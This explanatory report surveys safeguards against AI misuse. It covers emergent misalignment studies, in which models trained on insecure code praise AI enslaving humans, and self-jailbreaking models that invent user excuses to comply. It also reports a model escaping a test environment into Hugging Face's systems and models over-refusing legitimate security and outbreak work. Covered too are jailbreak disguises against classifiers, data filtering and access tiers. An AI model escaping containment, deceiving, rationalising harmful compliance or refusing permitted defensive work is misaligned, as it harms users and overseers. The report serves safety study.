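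The number of accounts can differ from the number of offenders. The man in Bangladesh went through 29 accounts, while a single account in one of the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Some offenders use other people's accounts. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers steal access to paid AI services, and Anthropic describes a political hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen access. At first, this activity looks to the developer like a legitimate customer's. When offenders run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do with it.

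Experts' general impressions also differ. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, says it is safe to assume that all of them use AI "in some capacity". The security company Sophos studied criminal forums and found that only a limited number of offenders had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people. Both statements can be true, since someone who uses AI only to translate one email still uses it in some capacity. But Hultquist was stating an assumption, and researchers who study forums see only what criminals are willing to discuss there.

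## What happens when harmful text goes into training, or is kept out?

Anyone who has harmful text, whether a person or a model wrote it, can also use it to train a model. Developers make misuse harder when they pair harmful requests with refusals or label harmful passages to train a classifier. But training a model to imitate the same text can undo its refusals and have much wider unintended effects.

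### Training on bad code

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on one narrow kind of bad example made it behave badly in unrelated matters, which they called emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw and did not mention it. Evans explains in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that the requests seemed to come from beginners, who might have used the bad code.

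The researchers then asked the model neutral questions, such as what it thought about humans and AI. Its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, admiration for the Nazis, or dangerous advice without a warning, even though the training set contained only code.

About 20 percent of the model's answers to eight questions were misaligned, according to Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. But the researchers had picked those eight because they produced interesting behaviour. A fairer estimate is 6 percent, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance.

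A comparison model trained on secure code showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it. Another, trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a reason such as teaching, showed almost none. The misalignment therefore seemed to come from training on examples in which the assistant slipped in flaws unasked, rather than from the flaws alone.

The third model had learned to accept harmful requests, so it was in effect permanently jailbroken. The insecure-code model, by contrast, still refused most harmful requests but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. A benchmark of harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

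An ordinary jailbreak affects only one conversation because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training on harmful text changes the weights, so anyone who uses the retrained copy may get a bad answer, including people who asked for nothing harmful.

### How often does it happen?

Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that experts surveyed before publication had not expected the result. They reproduced it in models with as few as half a billion parameters. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions for each field, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong sets of answers. Training on correct answers did not cause misalignment, but training on either kind of wrong answer did in every field. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested that a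 user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, which is worrying because they are harder to screen out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports that text written by people produced broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with.

Results for other models vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, but among 12 open-weight models they found it consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They trained each model twice and counted the effect as consistent only if it appeared both times.

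Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 sets of bad examples and measured eight kinds of behaviour. They calculated each change as

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so a rise from 50 to 75 percent gives a shift of 0.5, or half of the possible increase. For 12 of the sets, they also trained models on the same requests with good answers, and these models changed very little.

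The average shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but both extremes may be partly misleading. Ministral lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. The training method reached less of Qwen's unusual network. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test whether the effect becomes more consistent above 200 billion.

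Deception rose in all eight models, though barely in Qwen3.8-27B, and was the behaviour that changed most for nine of the 13 training sets. Gemma-4-31B had an average shift of 0.079, but its shift for deception was 0.425. The models were already deceptive in 46 to 70 percent of answers before training, so the increases in percentage points are smaller than these shifts may suggest.

The choice of questions also affects the result. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers, but the larger test showed an increase in discrimination.

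### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

A common explanation is that the model imitates a type of character, such as the villains in its pre-training text. Evans suggests that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write code with hidden flaws, so each example makes the assistant slightly more malicious. The change spreads beyond code because no other examples in the training set require the model to stay helpful elsewhere.

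OpenAI's researchers found evidence for this inside GPT-4o. They looked for patterns of internal activity that became stronger after training on bad examples, and found one that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the retrained versions.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar experiments on four open-weight models. Strengthening a single pattern produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text associated with these patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Both teams changed the patterns directly, so they have good evidence that the patterns can cause misalignment. They have less evidence about why bad code strengthens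 the patterns.

Another possibility is that the new training wears away the good behaviour that developers taught. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models which started out better aligned deteriorated more, as this explanation would predict. However, Evans reports the same effect in base models, and OpenAI found about as much of it in a helpful-only GPT-4o as in the ordinary version when both learned from example answers. Losing refusal training therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

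### Apparent repairs can hide the problem

Emergent misalignment may be harder to fix than it first looked. OpenAI reported that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein found that ending training early could usually avoid it, since models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before misalignment appeared. But *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the apparent quick repair in its own experiments disappeared after controlling for differences in answer length.

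A model can also behave well in standard tests and badly elsewhere. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled code, the rate rose to 25 percent. With the same format, the rate was still 22 percent when only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code.

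Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a request resembled the code. Similarly, GPT-4.1 gave a significant number of misaligned answers after training on data in which users had asked for insecure code for teaching, but only when the test questions included cues from the training. The original comparison may therefore have overstated the difference between this data and the other insecure code.

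Developers rarely train a model on bad examples alone. If a few get into a large and mostly harmless training set, the standard tests may find nothing wrong. Screening the data has limits too. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Harmless training can also weaken refusals

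Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that models can stop refusing harmful requests without learning from any harmful text. They studied open-weight models that developers had trained further to reason about mathematics, science or code, and sent them the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. Although the requests contained no jailbreak, attack success rates rose from below 5 percent before the reasoning training to between 60 and 95 percent afterwards.

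The models' written reasoning often included a made-up excuse for the user. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then helped. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, though by this report's definitions it is simple compliance. The model in Biasini's bulk-mail case did something similar.

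Yong and Bach found invented excuses in only about 20 to 60 percent of the successful cases, so the excuses do not explain all of the lost refusals. They also set a low threshold for success, counting any answer rated 2 or higher on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

The models could still identify harmful requests. In more than 85 percent of the cases where the model invented an excuse, its reasoning also described the request as harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models labelled 95 to 99 percent of the requests unsafe. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because every request in the set was harmful.

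Yong and Bach tested whether the excuses affected the models' behaviour by stopping one model after an excuse and having it rewrite that sentence until it contained no excuse. They compared the model's internal activity after each version in 102 cases. The excuses shifted the activity towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the rewritten sentences had almost no effect.

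They then tested a remedy on a model whose original reasoning training had used 1,000 examples. They repeated the training with 50 more examples in which a model reasons about safety rules before answering. The new version refused more than 95 percent of harmful requests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. It still invented excuses in about 37 percent of its safe replies, but refused anyway. The main tests did not measure over-refusal, so it is less clear how often the new version refuses legitimate requests.

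### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

Because further training can undo refusals, developers can also try removing dangerous material before the model learns from it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the effect of filtering out text about biological threats. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter first found documents containing at least two terms from a list on the subject. The simpler version removed all of these documents, about 8 percent of those in the main stage of training. The other version used a classifier late in training to put back those that seemed harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation needed to train a model.

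The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary ones on questions about dual-use biology, and no better than chance on one version of the test. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. This largely failed, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to undo earlier protections that were added after training.

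O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material may be harder. The research dataset they used, together with related datasets and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well. The uplift may be small, because a person who can find the passage could read it without a model. A company that hosts its own model could use this weakness to help with dual-use questions, by giving only trusted customers access to a database of sensitive knowledge.

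The experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions, so they can't show how well filtering would work on a leading model that does long projects.

### A smaller effect on hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot applied a similar idea to one of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Before releasing it, the company removed security-related material from two later stages of training but kept general coding tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The released version solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained with that material.

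The released model failed 19 percent of the tasks, twice the 9.5 percent it would have failed without the cuts, but it remained a very capable hacker. It solved 81 percent, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The score rose by about 48 percentage points and would have risen by about 57 without the cuts, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase.

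Kimi had less to gain from filtering than the biology models did, for at least two reasons. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge K3 already contained. Finding flaws in software also relies on the ability to read and write code, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Maier reports that Moonshot said it aimed to avoid advancing the most dangerous capabilities through an open release, and that it considered the model still behind the best closed ones.

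### Deception is harder to filter out

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in only a small share of documents. For example, the vocabulary of a specialised laboratory method helps a filter find the papers that describe it, and a model that never reads those papers is unlikely to learn the method from novels or business letters.

Deceptive text draws on ordinary writing skill. A model can learn to write a fake missed-parcel message from genuine delivery messages, and to sound friendly or urgent from almost any correspondence. It would keep these abilities even if known scams were removed from its training data. Filtering out everything that could teach it to mislead would mean discarding much of the fiction, advertising, history and news that make it useful.

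Maini and colleagues found that, after safety training, models trained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text were sometimes less resistant to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that study and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than the unfiltered ones. Knowledge of scams also has legitimate uses, such as recognising a phishing email.

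Changing a model's pre-training data may not prevent emergent misalignment, even though Vetter and colleagues traced misaligned behaviour partly to stories about villains. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues that compared four versions of the pre-training data. After narrow training on bad examples, emergent misalignment appeared with all four, including the version that had produced the least misaligned model before that training.

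## How well do safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Filtering the training data and training a model to refuse both change the model itself. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also put safeguards around the model. Leading developers combine several safeguards, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next.

### Layers of defence

The innermost safeguard is the model's safety training. Classifiers inspect what users send and what the model writes. The company can also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns across many conversations and suspend the people responsible. It can limit the riskiest capabilities to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked.

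*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where a hole in one slice usually has solid cheese behind it. The layers help most if they have different weaknesses. Suppose three layers each miss 10 percent of harmful requests. If they fail independently, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same disguise fools every layer, as many as one in ten could get through.

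### From a written list to a filter

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to permit and what to block. This constitution is separate from the document that guides Claude's general behaviour. The chemistry list, for example, permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

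A helpful-only model writes requests that cover the whole list, along with harmful and harmless answers. Programs then translate and reword these examples and disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms. The researchers also add harmless material from contractors to teach the classifiers what to allow. When the company wants to forbid something new, it can edit the list and generate more examples without waiting for examples of real misuse.

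Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One checks the user's request. The other estimates, after every token of the model's answer, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but interrupts more legitimate ones.

Sharma and colleagues aimed to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a subject. They reason that a novice would need detailed, reliable answers to nearly every question. Preventing universal jailbreaks gives less protection against trained people who need help with only one or two steps.

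### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One entry seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Companies therefore need to test the software around a classifier as well as the classifier itself.

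The prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it using jailbreak attempts not used in its training. The guarded model refused over 95 percent of them, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. Refusals of ordinary requests on Claude's website rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 percent more computing. Both increases are moderate, but the thousands of hours of human testing were on the stricter prototype, not this version.

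### A cheaper version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing produced universal jailbreaks against the older design. Attackers disguised requests or answers so that neither classifier recognised them on its own. The disguises also made the model less accurate. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent, and another cut it to 32.3 percent. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expect attackers to find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

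The new classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it. This takes more computation, so the system first runs a lighter check on the model's internal activity, which has to be calculated anyway. In the final version, this check sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a more accurate classifier. In the table, which compares four versions, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

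| Version | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading request and answer | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with the cheap first check | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

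The clearest improvement is that the final version uses less computing. If the older design added about a quarter to the computing needed to run a model, the final version would add less than 1 percent.

There is weaker evidence that the final version is harder to break. Testers found serious weaknesses in the older design nearly four times as often per attempt, but they found only one in the final version. If the two were equally hard to break, a gap at least that large in the final version's favour would appear about 15 percent of the time.

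Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported in 2025. But they measured the older design's refusal rate at only 0.073 percent, so most of the apparent drop did not come from the new design.

No tester in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but outside experts found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

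### How long a bypass takes

Determined experts usually find a way past safeguards, so the time they need is more informative than whether they succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of government testing. UKTN (2025) reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. The UK government acknowledges that every system tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

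The talk *State of Jailbreaks* attributes the 40-fold increase to companies' spending on classifiers and extra training rather than to the models' greater ability. Protection also varies widely across companies and subjects. The speaker's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests. A model that takes hours to jailbreak on biology may therefore still be quick to jailbreak on a subject its developer has not prioritised.

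Five hours of a specialist's time would deter a casual user but not an organised group. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, other people can use it without repeating the work. How much harm it does then depends on how soon the company notices and fixes the fault.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it likewise said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them on a large scale. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours in a paid programme without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial.

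The US government imposed export controls on the model on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round its safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. But the classifier rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

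It is hard to judge whether the bypass justified withdrawing the model, because a jailbreak can get a model to give anything from mildly improper answers to a wide range of dangerous ones. Anthropic notes that developers and governments have no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks, and it published a draft scale after the controls ended.

### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

Even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare. Let m be the share of requests that are malicious and f the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks. Then

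legitimate requests blocked for each malicious request = f × (1 − m) / m.

Suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious and the filter wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. It will block about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one sent. Even if it catches every malicious request, only about 1 percent of the requests it blocks will be malicious. Halving the rate of wrongful blocks would still leave about 50 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one sent. The true share of malicious requests is unknown and probably varies widely by subject.

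A filter that wrongly blocks 100 requests for each one it correctly blocks can still be worthwhile, but only if the harm prevented by a correct block is at least 100 times as bad as a wrongful block. Blocking help with a weapon that could kill thousands easily meets that test. Blocking fraudulent letters about missed parcels probably does not, since it would inconvenience many honest businesses and a swindler could write the letter by hand. This may be one reason the strictest classifiers cover biology and hacking, while models write so much deceptive text on request.

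Companies can also make each wrongful block less disruptive. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user got a notice of the switch. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That is much higher than the 0.05 percent of requests that Cunningham and colleagues reported, partly because a session can contain many requests and partly because Fable 5's classifiers covered hacking and most of biology and chemistry as well as weapons.

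### Watching accounts as well as requests

Account monitoring can reduce the base-rate problem by combining evidence from many requests. If each legitimate request has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and the alarms are independent, a legitimate user who sends 50 requests has about a one in 50,000 chance of causing three or more. Someone who repeatedly asks for forbidden help would probably cause three quickly.

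False alarms tend to recur for the same users. A virologist asks about viruses all day, so a filter that misreads one question will probably misread many. Monitoring that acts on repeated flags would therefore protect people with varied interests but single out the specialists who most need help with sensitive subjects. A human investigator can consider the context, but needs time and has to read private conversations.

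Anthropic requires all traffic to its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, to be stored for 30 days. It says the records will help it detect new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false alarms. It promises to log every time an employee looks at the data, to delete nearly all of it after 30 days, and not to train models on it. Customers have to trust the company to keep these promises.

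Monitoring also lets a company respond without blocking. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, explains that Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into those it allows, monitors, or blocks. Monitoring suits dual-use requests that are innocent individually but may form a suspicious pattern together.

Companies often ban an account only after the user has an answer, and the ban can't take that answer back. The Next Web reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in summer 2025. OpenAI banned the accounts involved, but experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. A ban may prevent further help, but some offenders open another account.

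### Who bears the cost of over-refusal

Security workers often need to handle the same material as attackers. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work, such as explaining how a piece of malware operates. Bianco works for Talos, the Cisco group that analysed offenders' logs.

His main example is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When the company tried to investigate with its usual commercial model, the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. Hugging Face had the expertise to change models during an emergency, but Bianco points out that most organisations do not.

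The example does not show how often such refusals happen, or how much damage the delay caused. Bianco advises companies to measure how often their models refuse and to have a substitute ready. His colleague Biasini found that offenders could often get past refusals by falsely claiming permission. If both are right, some safeguards obstruct legitimate defenders while doing little to stop offenders who lie.

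The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. The filter may have worked as intended, since such information is dual-use. But during an outbreak, wrongly blocking researchers can endanger people, which is much worse than the inconvenience of having to reword a question.

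Over-refusal is partly a choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent.

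People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork probably benefited most from the new classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research, a much vaguer claim than its figure for the improvement.

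### Different access for different users

A better filter could distinguish schoolwork from virology, but it couldn't tell a nurse from a poisoner if both asked the same question. Developers therefore increasingly check who is asking.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for hacking and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes. When Anthropic first planned such access for biologists in June, it intended to remove only the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep those against hacking.

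Vetting works best for people at established institutions. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country the company does not serve may have an equally good reason to ask but find it harder to qualify. During an outbreak, tiered access would help researchers only if they had applied beforehand or could get approval within hours.

Companies also have to be able to tell who their users are. The June export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

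A mistake in vetting can be serious, because an approved user has fewer safeguards to overcome. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These attackers are also the best able to steal an approved customer's password, recruit an employee or set up a convincing company. Offenders already resell and steal access to ordinary accounts, so vetting has to continue after approval.

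### Holding a model back

If none of these layers is good enough, a developer can delay the release. Amodei (2026), who leads Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

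This admission is more persuasive than most companies' statements about their own safeguards because it cost Anthropic sales. It also suggests that a filter can become inadequate as a model's answers become more dangerous, even if the filter misses requests at the same rate, because each missed request causes more expected harm. The company then needs either a better filter or a smaller group of users.

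Outsiders can't easily check whether a filter has improved enough. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access to its models similar to what its employees have, which should make the company's judgment easier to examine. The pause also doesn't restrain other developers.

### Why these layers do not bind open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can make nearly all the decisions described so far themselves. They can remove the refusals and leave out any classifiers the developer supplies, and they need no account that the developer could monitor or suspend. Once the parameters are public, vetting early customers no longer limits who can use the model. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data is the main safeguard that stays with the model.

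A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add filters and monitor accounts. This protects people who use that service, but an offender can choose a different host or download the model. Bianco reports that state-backed attackers moved to models they ran themselves after leading services banned them.

Open release nevertheless has substantial benefits. Hugging Face could continue its investigation because it had a model whose use no other company controlled. Hospitals and businesses can run a model on their own computers and keep sensitive records there. Many of the experiments on refusals, emergent misalignment and filtered training data also required a model that researchers could examine or retrain. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its customers lost access overnight, which cannot happen to someone who already has a copy of an open-weight model.

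The strongest argument against open release is that it can't be undone. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks of the Amazon report. But if researchers discover a year after an open release that the model gives serious help with biological weapons, the people most likely to misuse it will have no reason to delete their copies.

Much of the disagreement depends on what else is available. Roughly,

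reduction in an offender's chance of success from guarding a model = chance with that model unguarded − chance with the best unrestricted alternative.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an offender has a 12 percent chance of succeeding with a leading closed model that has no safeguards and a 9 percent chance with an open-weight model. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would lower the offender's chance by only three percentage points. Releasing another open-weight model as capable as existing ones would add little risk, but releasing one as capable as the closed model would remove the protection those safeguards provide.

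Open-weight models can already write most deceptive text well enough, so withholding a new model would do little to prevent fraud. The case for restricting access is stronger in advanced biology and hacking, where a more capable model may help people do things that existing open-weight models can't. Even if open-weight models reach the same ability several months later, the restriction could give defenders time to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures.

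### Controls outside the model

Some safeguards work whichever model an offender uses, because they apply to what the person does with the model's output. A bank can delay an unusual payment and telephone the customer, which may stop a fraud whether a model or a person wrote the letter. A supplier can ask who a buyer is and why they need a sensitive material, which can also catch someone who got their instructions from a library.

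Malicious users also often make up a larger share of the total at this stage, because many people ask about dangerous subjects out of curiosity but few go on to order specialised materials. If one order in 1,000 were malicious, a check that wrongly stopped 0.1 percent of legitimate orders would stop about one legitimate order for each malicious one, compared with 100 in the earlier example. A supplier also handles far fewer orders than a chatbot handles requests, so its staff can examine doubtful orders individually.

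*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine measures against biological attacks, including restricting access to materials, looking for signs of misuse, and limiting access to sensitive information. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, suggests giving only legitimate scientists access to the biological data most open to misuse. This would extend tiered access from AI models to the data that people might use with them, but it could slow research that depends on open data.

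Checks on purchases and payments do little against harm that requires neither. Someone spreading propaganda may need only a few social media accounts, so the platforms have to find and remove those accounts. Someone attacking a computer may already have everything they need, and the best protection is to fix the flaw they would exploit before they use it. Preparing for an outbreak similarly limits the damage an attack can do. RAND treats this preparation partly as a deterrent, since attackers have less to gain from a biological attack if the health system can contain it quickly.
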